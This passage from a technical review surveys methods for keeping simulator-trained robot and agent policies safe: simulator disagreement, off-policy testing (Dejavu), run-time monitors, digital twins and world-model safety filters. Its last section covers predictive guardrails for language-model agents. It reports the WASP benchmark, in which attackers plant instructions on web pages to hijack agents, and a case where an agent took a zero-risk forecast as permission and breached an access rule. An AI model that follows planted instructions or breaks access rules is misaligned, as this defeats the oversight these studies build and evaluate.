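Using disagreement between simulators still worked in one test where all the training simulators shared a fault. In a simulated version of the race-car task, the training simulators left out the forces between the tyres and the ground, while the test simulator included them. SPiDR was the only one of four methods to meet the constraint. Widening the range of one parameter, the car's throttle, from 0.4–0.6 to as much as 0.1–0.9 did not make ordinary domain randomisation safe.

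A likely explanation is that the simulators disagree most where small changes have large effects, and omitted forces often do the most harm there too. On the cart-pole, for example, υ was highest for strong pushes when the pole was nearly upright, where it falls most easily. On their poster, As and colleagues call disagreement "a good heuristic". This is fair, because disagreement can guide a policy away from fragile situations but cannot measure an error that all the simulators share.

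### Choosing the weight of the penalty

The weight λ decides how cautious the policy is, and the designers need some knowledge of the real system to set it. The team's procedure has three steps:

1. Record the typical size of υ during training.
2. Choose a range of λ that makes the penalty about as large as the ordinary cost.
3. Start on the real robot with the largest λ in the range, then lower it until the measured cost is close to the limit.

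On the race car, the team tried weights of 45, 55, 60 and 65, and at 45 the car met the constraint and still reached the goal. The team used this procedure in its real-world experiments, so the final policies benefited from real trials even though all the training took place in simulation. The first trial is safe only if the starting weight is large enough, and designers have to judge that from experience with the simulator. Tangri and Calliess also found SPiDR safe in their tests, but with a penalty tuned for each environment.

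Lowering the cost limit during training would be simpler than adding a penalty. The team tried this on the race car with limits of 7.5 and zero, but the real car still exceeded its limit. With a limit of zero, the training algorithm found no policy that satisfied it. A lower limit also makes the policy equally cautious everywhere, while SPiDR's penalty mainly affects situations where the simulators disagree.

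### Adjusting caution at run time

A policy trained for every plausible road has to stay cautious even after an hour of driving on the real one. *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (Han and Feng, 2026) describes a policy that adapts as it collects real data. During training across random simulators, a neural network learns to summarise recent states, actions, rewards and costs as a short list of numbers, z, that describes the current dynamics. The policy takes z as an input, so it can brake earlier on a road that seems slippery.

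Early estimates of z are unreliable. Han and Feng show that the cost can exceed its limit by up to

L × (expected error in z after N real steps)

where L now measures how quickly the cost changes with z. To offset this, a second network predicts the whole distribution of future costs instead of only the average. At run time, the program looks at the costs above a chosen quantile η and adjusts the policy's action to bring their average down towards the limit. A high η makes the agent cautious. The program lowers η as real data accumulate and the estimate of z improves.

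Han and Feng tested the method in simulation on a navigation task and on a self-driving car following a human driver. They trained the policies in 2,048 simulators and then ran them in 64 new ones whose parameters could lie outside the training ranges.

| Average cost | Navigation, training | Navigation, new simulators | Driving, training | Driving, new simulators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit | 10 | 10 | 20 | 20 |
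| One simulator | 9.7 | 29.6 | 19.3 | 31.0 |
| Domain randomisation | 9.6 | 35.9 | 15.4 | 21.6 |
| SPiDR | 9.95 | 11.2 | 15.6 | 18.5 |
| Han and Feng's method | 9.5 | 8.9 | 14.0 | 16.8 |

Their method also earned more reward than SPiDR in the new simulators on both tasks. Without the adjustable caution, the cost in the navigation task began above the limit and fell only as the agent collected data, so the early caution was necessary to keep the cost within the limit.

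The guarantee applies only after some minimum number of real steps, and the program uses simulations to set how quickly it can become less cautious. The guarantee also assumes that the real dynamics fall within the range of simulators used in training. If none of those simulators had a brake delay, the network would not have learned a value of z for delayed brakes, and might assign the delay the value for a slippery road instead.

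The method also assumes that the real dynamics are unknown but fixed. A car that had become less cautious on dry tarmac could therefore take too much risk when it reached ice. Han and Feng suggest adding a detector for changes in the dynamics in future work.

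## Testing against reality before and during use

Engineers can train a policy in a simulator but use real data, rather than the simulator, to judge whether it is safe. Running the new policy provides that data but risks real accidents during the test. If an older policy is already operating safely, engineers can often use its records instead.

### Judging a policy that has never acted

Suppose the vehicle has to stop at a line, and each overrun counts as a loss of 1. The existing policy chooses at random between braking at once, in 90 per cent of approaches, and holding speed for 0.1 s, in the other 10 per cent. A candidate policy would hold speed in 50 per cent of them. The engineers have records of 1,000 approaches under the existing policy.

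| Action | Approaches | Overruns | Weight | Weighted overruns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake at once | 900 | 2 | 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 | 1.1 |
| Hold first | 100 | 4 | 0.5/0.1 = 5 | 20 |

The weights show how much more or less often the candidate would take each action than the existing policy does. The weighted total is 21.1, so the engineers can estimate, without letting the candidate drive, that it would overrun in about 2.1 per cent of approaches, compared with 0.6 per cent for the existing policy.

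This is importance sampling again, but it reweights the policy's actions instead of the road conditions. If a run has many steps, the weight at step t is the product of the ratios up to that point:

ρₜ = product over steps 0 to t of [candidate's probability of the action ÷ existing policy's probability of it]

The probability of a run depends on the policy's choices and on the real dynamics. Both policies face the same dynamics, so dividing one probability by the other cancels that part and leaves only the action probabilities, which the engineers can calculate exactly. If the brakes respond late, the recorded overruns already include the effect of the delay, even if nobody knows about it.

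The method needs an existing policy that sometimes takes every action the candidate might take. A policy that always brakes at once provides no data about holding. Long runs are also a problem because the ratios multiply. A ratio of 1.1 at each of 100 steps gives a weight of almost 14,000, and a single run with that weight can dominate the estimate.

### Dejavu

Tangri and Calliess built a full deployment procedure on this idea in November 2026 and called it Dejavu. It works as follows:

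1. Start with a baseline policy that is known to be safe, or test its safety on its own real runs.
2. Train a candidate in the simulator, starting from the baseline and penalising large departures from it. Then freeze the candidate.
3. Run the baseline in the real environment. For each run, compute what the candidate's cost would have been, X = Σₜ γᵗ × min(ρₜ, ρ_max) × cₜ, where cₜ is the cost at step t, γ is the discount factor and ρ_max is a cap on the weight.
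4. Compute an upper bound on the average of X, and add a small allowance for costs after the last recorded step.
5. If the total is within the cost limit, promote the candidate, which becomes the new baseline. Otherwise, collect more baseline runs and check again.
6. Refuse the candidate if the data budget runs out or a pass looks unlikely. Then train another one.

The rule for promoting a candidate has to be strict, but the rule for rejecting one early can be fairly loose, because a wrong rejection wastes a good candidate without harming anyone.

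### A bound that allows stopping at any time

An ordinary 95 per cent bound assumes that the engineers fix the number of runs in advance. If they check after every batch and stop at the first pass, an unsafe candidate gets many chances to pass by luck. Dejavu avoids this with a bound based on betting.

Let Y be the weighted cost X divided by its largest possible value, and let m be the cost limit on the same scale. An imaginary gambler starts with a capital of 1 and bets that the average of Y is below m. Each run multiplies the capital by

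1 + λ(m − Y)

where λ is the size of the bet, which the program chooses before it looks at the run. A cheap run increases the capital and a costly one reduces it.

If the candidate's true average is m or higher, the bets are at best fair, so the capital does not grow on average. The probability that it ever reaches 1/α is then at most α, by Ville's inequality. With α = 0.05, the capital has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever growing from 1 to 20 if the candidate is unsafe. This bound covers every possible stopping time, so the engineers can check as often as they like. The upper bound in step 4 is the lowest limit at which the gambler would already have reached 1/α.

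### How much real data a test needs

The data cost depends mainly on the slack s, which is the gap between the cost limit and the average of X. Let σ² be the variance of X, w its range, and Γ the range minus the limit. If costs after the last recorded step are negligible, Tangri and Calliess prove that

average number of runs to promotion ≥ 2 ln(1/α) × max[(1 + σ²/s²)/κ, Γ/s]

with κ = (w + Γ)/2Γ.

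Suppose the range is 50, the limit is 10, the slack is 2, the variance is 25 and the test level α is 0.05. Then Γ is 40 and κ is 1.125. The two terms in the brackets are 6.4 and 20, so the candidate needs at least about 120 runs on average. The betting game gives nearly the same number. The limit is 0.2 of the range, and the largest bet Dejavu allows at that limit is 0.625. A run with the average cost of 8 then multiplies the capital by 1.025, so the capital grows from 1 to 20 after about 121 such runs.

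Halving the slack to 1 doubles the minimum to about 240 runs. Halving it again more than doubles the minimum, to about 540, because the variance term grows with the inverse square of the slack. Approving a candidate that is only just safe can therefore take a very large number of runs.

### What the simulator still affects

Only step 2 uses the simulator. A poor simulator tends to produce candidates whose real cost is close to the limit or above it. Candidates just below the limit need many runs to pass, while those above it have negative slack and pass with probability at most α, however much data the engineers collect. The quality of the simulator therefore affects how much real data it takes to find an acceptable policy, but not the guarantee for the policies that pass.

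Tangri and Calliess use the simulation lemma to show that, apart from the allowance for late costs, the slack is at least the real cost limit, minus the limit used in simulation, minus a bound on the error in the simulated cost. Engineers who distrust their simulator can gain slack by training with a stricter limit in simulation.

The proof requires that nobody trains or chooses a candidate using real data from the current baseline, because the candidate could then fit chance patterns in the records used to test it. Engineers can recalibrate the simulator on those records, but they have to wait for the next promotion before using the recalibrated simulator to train candidates.

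### An error budget for unlimited updates

If every test had a 5 per cent chance of error, a mistake would become likely after enough updates. Dejavu instead divides a fixed allowance for error among all future tests, in shares of 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, which add up to 1. In the experiments, this allowance was 7.5 per cent. A further 2.5 per cent covered the possibility that the initial policy was unsafe, for a total of 10 per cent.

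This schedule alone would give the tenth test a level of only 0.07 per cent. To slow the decline, Dejavu passes a test's level on to the next test whenever the candidate is promoted. This is legitimate because a safe promotion uses up none of the allowance, and if the promotion was unsafe, the one failure that the guarantee counts has already happened. If every test promotes its candidate, the level settles at about 4.8 per cent.

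When the program refuses a candidate, it uses up that candidate's level, but it can reuse the same baseline runs for the next one. It sets aside levels for later candidates before collecting any of these runs, because the proof would fail if the levels depended on the data.

### Three simulated benchmarks

Tangri and Calliess tested Dejavu on three tasks, with 20 training runs per task. The "real" environment was also a simulator, set up to be harsher than the one used for training.

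| Task | Each step costs 1 if the agent | How the "real" version differed |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetahVelocity | runs faster than 3.21 m/s | Stronger motors, less mass and damping |
| PointGoal | enters a hazard | Stronger motors, different mass, less damping, actions delayed by one step |
| IcyLake | is on an icy tile | Success setting of 0.30–0.40 instead of 0.50 |

They compared it with three other methods. Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) trains directly in the real environment. High-confidence policy improvement (HCPI), which Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh introduced in 2015, also tests candidate policies on the records of an existing policy. But it fixes the amount of data in advance, and its guarantee covers one test at a time. SPiDR penalises disagreement between simulators and deploys its policies without testing them.

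Dejavu stayed within its error budget on all three tasks. HCPI and SPiDR were also safe but earned less reward, and HCPI barely improved on the initial policy. CPO earned the most reward but often deployed policies that exceeded the cost limit. SPiDR used no real data in training, but its designers' tuning procedure uses data from real trials, which the comparison did not count.

Twenty runs are too few to confirm that the failure rate is within a 10 per cent limit. Even if none of them had deployed an unsafe policy, that would show with 95 per cent confidence only that the rate is below about 14 per cent.

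Dejavu also needed a lot of data. On HalfCheetahVelocity, X could range up to about 272, while the limit was 5. By the formula above, a first candidate with a real cost of 3 would need at least 1,060 runs on average, each 1,000 steps long. Dejavu used an average of 9.6 million real steps per training run on this task. A simulation can run that many steps quickly, but a real robot taking 60 steps a second would need almost two days of continuous operation.

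### Where the guarantee could fail

The proof assumes that the weights never exceed the cap, but they did in the experiments. Without the cap, the average weight at each step is exactly 1, so the difference between 1 and the capped average shows how much the cap removed. The capped averages were 0.80 on HalfCheetahVelocity, 0.92 on PointGoal and 0.98 on IcyLake.

Capping always lowers the estimated cost, which can make a policy look safer than it is. Tangri and Calliess bound the resulting error. If the average weight were 0.80 at every step of HalfCheetahVelocity, the estimate could be too low by up to 20, four times the cost limit. The actual error was probably much smaller, because that figure assumes the maximum cost wherever the cap applies. Still, the good results on this task are evidence that the method works in practice, but they don't confirm the theorem.

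The runs must also be independent, and the real dynamics must stay the same. A delivery robot that operates all day does not restart from a fresh random state every few minutes. If engineers collect baseline runs in summer, they cannot rely on the test to judge the candidate on winter roads. Tangri and Calliess leave both problems to future work.

The test limits expected cost over whole runs, so the vehicle would still need a run-time check of whether holding is safe on its current approach.

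### Trying simulated policies on a real robot

Without a suitable baseline, testers have to let the new policies act. *SafeAPT* (Kaushik, Arndt and Kyrki, 2022) describes a way to choose which ones to try. The program first uses simulation to build a large collection of policies for different goals. It runs each policy under many dynamics, records its worst safety score, and keeps the safest policy for each goal.

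On the real robot, the program predicts each policy's real safety score with a Gaussian process that starts from the simulated scores and learns from every trial. It considers a policy only if

predicted score − κ × standard deviation ≥ required score

where κ sets the degree of caution, and picks the one that promises the greatest improvement in reward. If the Gaussian process is accurate, each trial breaks the requirement with a probability of at most 2.3 per cent when κ is 2. Over 15 trials, that could add up to 34 per cent.

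A real robot arm used the method to hit a hockey puck towards a target while keeping it at least 10 cm from the table's edge. In eight repetitions of 15 trials each, the puck never came too close. The program averaged 4.4 violations per repetition when it used the simulated scores without updating them, and 3.0 when it built the collection under only one friction value. Preventing violations therefore required both varied simulation and real feedback.

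By the 3/N rule, 120 trials without a violation bound the violation rate below about 2.5 per cent, if the trials can be treated as independent. That rate is acceptable for trials with a puck. However, the bound depends on the Gaussian process, and the simulated scores influence its predictions, so a misleading simulator can make the first trials dangerous. Dejavu's guarantee does not have this weakness.

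### Learning safely after deployment

Safe exploration means improving a policy in the real world while keeping every intermediate policy safe, not just the final one (*On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, 2026).

Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, start from a cautious policy trained in a simulator or on old data. Their method, SOOPER, lets a new policy act as long as

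cost so far + pessimistic estimate of the remaining cost < cost limit

The estimate assumes that the agent takes the proposed action and then follows the cautious policy. If the limit is 10 and the agent has already incurred 4, the new policy may act when the estimate is 5, but the cautious policy takes over when it is 7. Like SPiDR's penalised cost, the estimate includes a penalty for uncertainty, in this case the uncertainty of a model learned from real data. As data accumulate, the penalty shrinks and the cautious policy steps in less often.

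Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, this method keeps the expected cost within the limit in every episode, and that the policy approaches the best safe one. In five repetitions with a real remote-controlled race car, the final policy earned about twice the reward of the simulator-trained policy, and the car stayed within the cost limit throughout training.

The proof assumes a cautious policy that is safe under every plausible dynamics, so if that policy comes from a simulator, the sim-to-real gap must have a known limit. The proof also assumes known limits on how sharply the dynamics can change, and a learned model with reliable error estimates. The practical version estimates uncertainty from disagreement among neural networks, which may not be reliable enough. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) instead requires each policy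 to meet the constraint in every model in a finite sampled set. It also proves safety throughout learning under regularity conditions, and reports tests on real robots.

In *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety*, Ni and Kamgarpour (2026) prepare many policies in advance, one for each kind of world that the simulators can represent, and one more policy that is safe in all of them. In the real world, the program starts with the safe policy, then uses the most promising of the other policies in a small share of episodes. If the measured rewards or costs differ too much from the predictions, it drops that policy and tries the next. Otherwise, it gradually increases that policy's share of episodes.

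"Safe" here again means safe on average. Suppose the discount factor is 0.99 and the safe policy meets its constraint with a margin of 5, in the same units as the total cost. The first mixture then runs the candidate in at most about one episode in 41. This keeps the average within the limit even if the candidate does as badly as possible every time, but the candidate could still run someone over in one of those episodes.

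The paper also proves how much real data the task needs. Apart from slowly growing factors, the number of samples is proportional to

C / [ξ²ε²(1 − γ)⁵]

where ξ is the safe policy's margin, ε is the permitted shortfall in reward, and C is the number of simulators needed to cover the possible worlds. In the worst case no algorithm can do substantially better. Halving the safety margin therefore at least quadruples the data. With many unknown parameters spread evenly over wide ranges, C becomes so large that the preparation in simulation hardly helps. The guarantee also assumes that the real world comes from the same distribution as the simulators, and the experiments used only a small grid world.

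### A laboratory between simulation and reality

Car makers test cars on tracks before driving them on public roads. *Sim-to-Lab-to-Real* (2022) adds a similar stage to robot training. Hsu, Ren and colleagues first train two policies in varied simulations, one to do the task and one to avoid collisions. In the Lab stage, the robot then practises in conditions closer to those it will finally be used in. The safety policy takes over whenever it predicts that the task policy's action would make a collision unavoidable.

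The Lab stage also provides a guarantee about places the robot has not seen. It trains a whole distribution of policies and applies PAC-Bayes theory, which limits how much worse their average result can be in new environments. Such bounds commonly have the form

average success in new environments ≥ average success in N Lab environments − √{[KL + ln(2√N/δ)] / 2N}

KL measures how far the Lab stage moved the distribution of policies from the one learned in simulation, and δ is the probability that the bound fails. With 1,000 environments, a KL of 5 and a δ of 1 per cent, the bound is about 8 percentage points below the success rate in the Lab, so a rate of 90 per cent there would guarantee about 82 per cent in new environments.

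This method reduced safety violations during Lab training by up to 77 per cent compared with earlier methods, and the team also tested it on a four-legged robot in real indoor spaces. But the guarantee holds only if the real environments come from the same distribution as the Lab ones. The Lab in the experiments consisted of rendered rooms, so applying the bound to real rooms meant assuming that the rendering and physics were realistic enough. A physical laboratory would make much of that assumption unnecessary, but the N environments would then have to be real rooms.

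### Comparing predictions with what happens next

A policy can pass every test before deployment and become unsafe when the brakes wear. Run-time monitoring checks for such changes by repeatedly comparing the simulator's prediction with the next measurement. For example, the brake delay missing from the simulator causes a prediction error about 13 times as large as the spread of the simulated speeds, so a single hard stop on an empty road would reveal it.

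The monitor needs a threshold that separates ordinary errors from alarming ones. Setting a separate threshold for each step produces too many false alarms, because the small chance of one at each step adds up over a long run. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) calibrates a threshold for the whole run, using conformal prediction on a robot's successful runs. If new runs resemble the old ones, the share of successful runs with a false alarm stays below a chosen level. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) calibrates prediction errors in a similar way but leaves out a correction for small samples, so its level is approximate.

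A limit on false alarms does not limit missed failures, because a monitor could meet it with a threshold so high that it never raises an alarm. Limiting misses requires calibrating on examples of unsafe behaviour, which are harder to get. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) controls the miss rate, and its main method kept the observed rate below the chosen limit.

### Keeping the simulator in step with the machine

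A simulator that runs alongside a particular machine and receives its sensor data is often called a digital twin. In *Real-is-Sim*, Abou-Chakra, Sun and colleagues (2025) built one for a robot arm that pushes a T-shaped block. Sixty times a second, the program compares camera images with images rendered from the simulation and applies imaginary forces to the simulated block until the images match. The policy controls the simulated arm, and the real arm copies its joint positions.

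Correcting the twin's state stops small errors from accumulating over a long run, because each new prediction starts from the corrected state. But the program leaves mass, friction and other physical parameters fixed. If the simulated friction is wrong, the twin can show the block in the right place at every moment and still mispredict where the next push will send it. A look-ahead check would then rely on that wrong prediction. To fix this, the program would also have to re-estimate the parameters, as Yu and Liu's robot did after its axle broke.

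Corrections also depend on sensor data that has not been tampered with. *BALLAST* (2026) describes a digital twin used to vet changes to an industrial plant's computer network. An attacker who falsifies the plant's sensor records could make the twin inaccurate, so the design includes a separate monitor that checks the twin against the laws of physics.

### Falling back in time

When the errors exceed their calibrated range, the agent should stop relying on the simulator. *Twin-Fidelity-Aware Resolution of Direct xApp Conflicts in Open RAN* (2026) describes a program for mobile phone networks that then returns to the action that has worked best on the live network. This is sensible if the network changes slowly, but it would be dangerous for the vehicle, because holding speed works well until there is no longer room to stop.

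*Trans-Domain Digital Twin* (2026) recommends a fallback that is simple, independent and tested in advance. Independence matters because the backup policy in model predictive shielding is safe only from states that the simulator correctly identifies as recoverable. If the monitor shows that the simulator is wrong, its judgements about which states are recoverable may be wrong too. *GURU* (2026) plans a stricter arrangement for a small nuclear reactor. As the prediction error rises, the program would stop accepting proposals from a learned controller and drive the reactor towards a state in which the chain reaction dies out.

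The alarm also has to come early enough for the vehicle to respond. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) says that designers should specify a response and a deadline for every condition they monitor. If the vehicle first detects its brake delay 9 m from an obstacle, it is already braking as hard as it can, so the alarm cannot help. The paper also advises watching for gradual signs of trouble, such as a safety filter that intervenes more and more often.

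Some simulator errors stay hidden during ordinary driving. When the vehicle brakes gently, it slows by the same amount whether the friction coefficient μ is 0.5 or 0.8, so the simulator's predictions can be accurate for months while its value of μ is badly wrong. The error appears only when the vehicle brakes hard, which may be in an emergency. Occasional hard stops on an empty road would reveal it sooner, though they would wear the tyres and startle some passengers.

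## When the simulator is itself learned

The simulators in the braking example consist of formulas that somebody wrote. Engineers can instead train a neural network on recordings of a system to predict what happens next. Researchers call this a world model. World models are attractive where nobody could write the equations, as with folding cloth or a company's website.

A world model may have a billion parameters, but none of them is the friction coefficient. If a test shows that a road is slippery, the designers have to collect recordings from slippery roads and retrain the network, because they can't just enter a lower coefficient.

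Structural errors are also harder to find. An engineer can read a hand-written simulator's code and notice that it models the brakes as engaging instantly. A network's errors follow no known formula, so the engineer has to look for them by comparing its predictions with real outcomes. Because training makes the network's output resemble real recordings, a false prediction can look as convincing as a true one.

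### Video models of robots

*Uranus* (D-Robotics Large Model Team, 2026) describes a video model that simulates robot arms. The model receives camera images, a description of the robot's body and the joint positions planned for the next four frames. It generates those frames for every camera, adds them to its history, and repeats. It has no input for an object's mass or friction, and the team points out that without them, it may be impossible to predict how far a pushed object will slide. The model also assumes the arm will reach the planned joint positions, so it cannot predict that a weak motor will fail to reach them.

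The model predicts the robot's movements better than their effects. In one unfamiliar task, the simulated arm reached for a lamp along roughly the right path, but the lamp stayed off. Five people compared simulated runs with recordings of the real robots. On average, they judged that the movements and outcome matched in 86 per cent of 100 examples from the training data, but in only 58 per cent of 50 examples the model had not seen.

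The team also tested whether the model's internal features help to predict if a short action will succeed, using 1,919 actions in RoboTwin, a conventional robot simulator. A small network given both the planned action and the features ranked a random successful action above a random failed one 74 per cent of the time, compared with 68 per cent given the planned action alone and 50 per cent for guessing. A look-ahead check has to choose between actions from the same starting state, which is harder. For those comparisons, the network was right 67 per cent of the time with the features and 64 per cent without them.

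The version of Uranus in this test was trained on failed attempts as well as successful ones, unlike the legged-robot simulators whose recordings contained no falls. After similar training, the success rates of nine policies in Uranus had a correlation of 0.98 with their success rates in RoboTwin. A world model can therefore rank whole policies well and still be unreliable for judging a single action.

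### Safety filters in latent space

Many world models compress each camera image into a list of numbers, called the latent state z, and predict the next z from the current z and the action. A safety check can use z directly, without generating an image. *AnySafe* (2025) defines a latent safety filter as two functions of z. One estimates how close the robot is to a failure it cannot avoid, and the other is a policy that steers it away from failure.

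Let l(z) be a learned score that is negative in failure states. The safety value is then

V(z) = the smaller of l(z) and the highest V(next z) that any action can reach

A negative V means the world model predicts failure even under the best actions. The filter allows a proposed action if the predicted next state has a V above some threshold, and otherwise the safety policy takes over. This resembles model predictive shielding, except that both V and the safety policy are learned inside the world model. One error in the model can therefore make an unrecoverable state look recoverable and also cause the safety policy to learn the wrong way to recover.

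In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) trained a world model on 1,500 runs of a simulated car, then added a slippery region where the car moved 1.5 times as fast. UNISafe, an existing filter, looks for disagreement among several networks, but the networks kept agreeing until the car crashed. SPiDR's simulators would likewise agree if they all left out a brake delay. Another filter, ACoFi, compares the safety value with the target used to train it. It also missed the change at first because both numbers came from the same wrong model.

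Cao and Bansal's own filter measures the error in each prediction by comparing the predicted z with the z computed from the next camera image. It uses recent errors to set a radius around each new prediction, then judges the action by the lowest safety value within that radius. The setting that controls the radius changes after every step. In the experiments, it moved 0.04 towards more caution when an error fell outside the radius, and 0.01 back when an error fell inside. These changes balance out when one error in five falls outside the radius.

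Their theorem only loosely limits how often the error exceeds the radius. With the settings for a simulated robot arm, it guarantees with 95 per cent probability that this happens in at most a fraction 0.30 + 17/T of steps, where T is the number of steps. Over 100 steps, that allows 47 per cent. The theorem also doesn't directly limit how often accidents happen. The filter can respond only to errors that have already appeared, and Cao and Bansal acknowledge that it has no formal safety guarantee.

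It still outperformed its rivals in several tests. In one, the team replayed recordings of a real arm using a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin, with the world model's camera images delayed by ten steps. The best rival rescued half as many failing throws as it did. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) describes a related filter that guards against the worst dynamics in a calibrated set. When the physical parameters varied, this filter failed less often than one that relied on average outcomes.

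### When the latent state leaves out the obstacle

None of these filters can avoid a danger that the latent state omits. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) tested this with a simulated ball in a maze, using 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the position of a block. In each pair, the same push was safe in one scene and caused a collision in the other. The block was visible in the camera images, but the world model's latent state did not record it. The filter therefore treated both scenes in every pair the same way, refusing the push in 484 pairs and allowing it in 116.

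They compared three designs, each with a threshold meant to accept at most 2 per cent of hazardous actions:

| What the filter uses | Hazards accepted | Hazards caused by the block accepted | Safe actions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| The world model's latent state | 1.8% | 15.3% | 30.2% |
| A latent state trained on prediction and safety labels together | 2.1% | 11.6% | 31.8% |
| A separate network trained only on safety labels | 2.1% | 2.9% | 16.1% |

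All three filters were close to the 2 per cent target overall, but the first accepted nearly one in six of the hazards that the block caused. Its overall rate was still near the target because it could detect the other hazards, collisions with walls, from the ball's position. When the filters supervised a planner, the ball reached 39 per cent of reachable goals with the first filter and 72 per cent with either the third filter or no filter.

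The guarantee comes from conformal prediction, so it relies on the hazards encountered in use being similar to those in the calibration data. Mootz and colleagues calibrated on random pushes and left pushes chosen by a planner to future work.

### Asking a language model what an action will do

Language-model agents that operate computers act on files, accounts and websites instead of physical objects. An agent setting up a Python project might upgrade the computer's main copy of Python. The project would then run, but other programs that need the old version would break. A guardrail that checks only the current action could easily approve the upgrade.

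Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *SafePred*, use a language model as the simulator. Their guardrail works as follows:

1. Before the task, a language model turns written safety documents into a list of rules.
2. The agent proposes an action, such as a click or a command.
3. A second language model, the world model, receives the action, a text description of the screen, the task, the rules, the agent's plan and up to seven recent steps. It predicts what will change on the screen and how the action will affect the rest of the task.
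4. The world model lists the rules that the action would break, and the program turns the list into a risk score.
5. If the score is at or below a threshold, the agent may act. Otherwise the program blocks the action, explains the problem, and asks the agent to revise its action and its plan.

The world model predicts the long-term effect directly instead of simulating later steps one by one, because Chen and colleagues consider long rollouts unreliable in this setting. The score measures how serious the predicted violations are, not how likely they are.

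The SafePred experiments used an agent based on GPT-4o. The OS-Harm benchmark consists of desktop tasks, and in the WASP benchmark attackers plant instructions on web pages to hijack the agent. HarmonyGuard is an earlier guardrail that makes no predictions.

| | OS-Harm, rules kept | OS-Harm, task completed | WASP, rules kept | WASP, task completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guardrail | 87% | 22% | 54.8% | 63.1% |
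| HarmonyGuard | 93% | 24% | 92.9% | 76.2% |
| SafePred | 99% | 35% | 97.6% | 97.6% |

These are large gains, but they say little about delayed harm, which is the reason for predicting at all. Only 44 of the 100 OS-Harm tasks involved long-term risks, and the unguarded agent already kept the rules in 41 of them. SafePred kept them in all 44, but so did a general instruction to be safe, although with that instruction the agent completed only one task. SafePred's overall results imply that it completed 11, compared with 10 for the unguarded agent. (The paper gives 35 per cent for these tasks, which is its figure for all 100.)

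The guardrail raised the average number of tokens (the pieces of text that the models process) per task from about 133,000 to 248,000 and roughly tripled the time per task.

### Three related guardrails

*JANUS* (Xiong, Hao and colleagues, 2026) trains one model to summarise what will probably happen next and to judge whether it is safe. Training rewards a summary for matching the true continuation and for leading to a correct judgement. Across four benchmarks, attacks or unsafe behaviour succeeded in an average of 7 per cent of cases with this guardrail, compared with 40 per cent without one. On the benchmark for long-term planning, the rate was 7.5 per cent, but it rose to 16.3 per cent when the model judged without its summary. Giving the model the true continuation lowered the rate only to 5.3 per cent, so better forecasts alone would not have prevented most of the remaining failures.

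*DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the language model with a small network that keeps a latent summary of the agent's history. The network produces one score for immediate danger and another for danger that builds up over several steps, and the system then passes, holds or blocks the action. Each check takes about 25 milliseconds. In a live test, the agent had a safety rate of 73 per cent and kept 90 per cent of its usefulness. The thresholds come from safe runs, so they limit false alarms but not missed dangers.

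*SeerGuard* (2026) applies the idea to agents that operate phones. It first screens the user's instruction for malicious requests, then predicts in words what each action will do before the agent carries it out.

### Advisory and enforced predictions

Better results with a predictive guardrail do not show that the predictions caused the improvement. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* by running the same agents in three ways. With no prediction, the agent acted without consulting a world model. With advisory prediction, it could consult one and was free to ignore its prediction. With enforced prediction, a SafePred-style check had to approve each eligible action, and the agent had to revise any action the check blocked.

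The experiments used four agent models, each of which also served as its own world model, in two environments. HarnessAudit consists of office-style digital tasks with limits on which tools and information an agent may use, and it scores both safety adherence and task completion from 0 to 100. IS-Bench consists of simulated household tasks, and its safe success rate is the percentage of runs in which the agent completed the task and was confirmed to have done so safely. Each cell gives the results for no prediction, advisory prediction and enforced prediction, in that order.

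| Agent model | HarnessAudit, safety adherence | HarnessAudit, task completion | IS-Bench, safe success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 / 73.4 / 85.1 | 83.6 / 84.4 / 82.4 | 23.0 / 24.2 / 22.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 / 70.1 / 72.2 | 88.1 / 88.2 / 88.2 | 20.4 / 20.0 / 33.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 / 62.5 / 74.5 | 85.7 / 84.2 / 77.3 | 28.3 / 28.9 / 21.2 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 / 75.1 / 78.3 | 89.8 / 83.3 / 85.2 | 27.5 / 22.0 / 26.0 |

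On the digital tasks, enforced prediction improved safety adherence for all four models by 3 to 10 points, though GLM and GPT completed noticeably less of their work. On the household tasks, it clearly helped only Gemini, and GLM did worse. Advisory prediction had no consistent benefit in either environment.

Small differences in the table may not come from the world model's predictions. On IS-Bench, GPT's safe success fell from 27.5 to 22 per cent when the world model was available, even though GPT never used it. The predictions cannot have caused that fall, so it must be due to chance or to some other difference in the set-up.

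Agents that did consult the world model often failed to benefit. On HarnessAudit, agents consulted it in 25 to 47 per cent of runs and usually changed their next action afterwards, but at most 20 per cent of the recorded outcomes were corrections from unsafe to safe. Some agents treated a favourable forecast as permission to proceed. One prepared a compliance report, received a forecast of zero risk and filed the report unchanged. The benchmark recorded a breach of an access rule.

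Enforced prediction used 850,000 tokens per task on HarnessAudit, 6.3 times as many as without prediction. On IS-Bench it used 141,000, 3.2 times as many.

### Missed risks further ahead

Zhao and colleagues also tested the predictions separately, using seven models and recordings of past runs. They gave each model the start of a run and had it predict whether a particular action would be risky. Counting the current action as the first, the predictions covered up to six actions on HarnessAudit and three on IS-Bench.

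Accuracy stayed fairly high, partly because most actions were safe. If 5 actions in 100 are risky, a model that never gives a warning is 95 per cent accurate. Recall, the share of risky actions that the model flags, is more informative. Recall fell sharply after the first action for several models, but it fell less for Qwen-AgentWorld, which was built to simulate agents' environments. Giving the models the full rules for the task sometimes improved recall.

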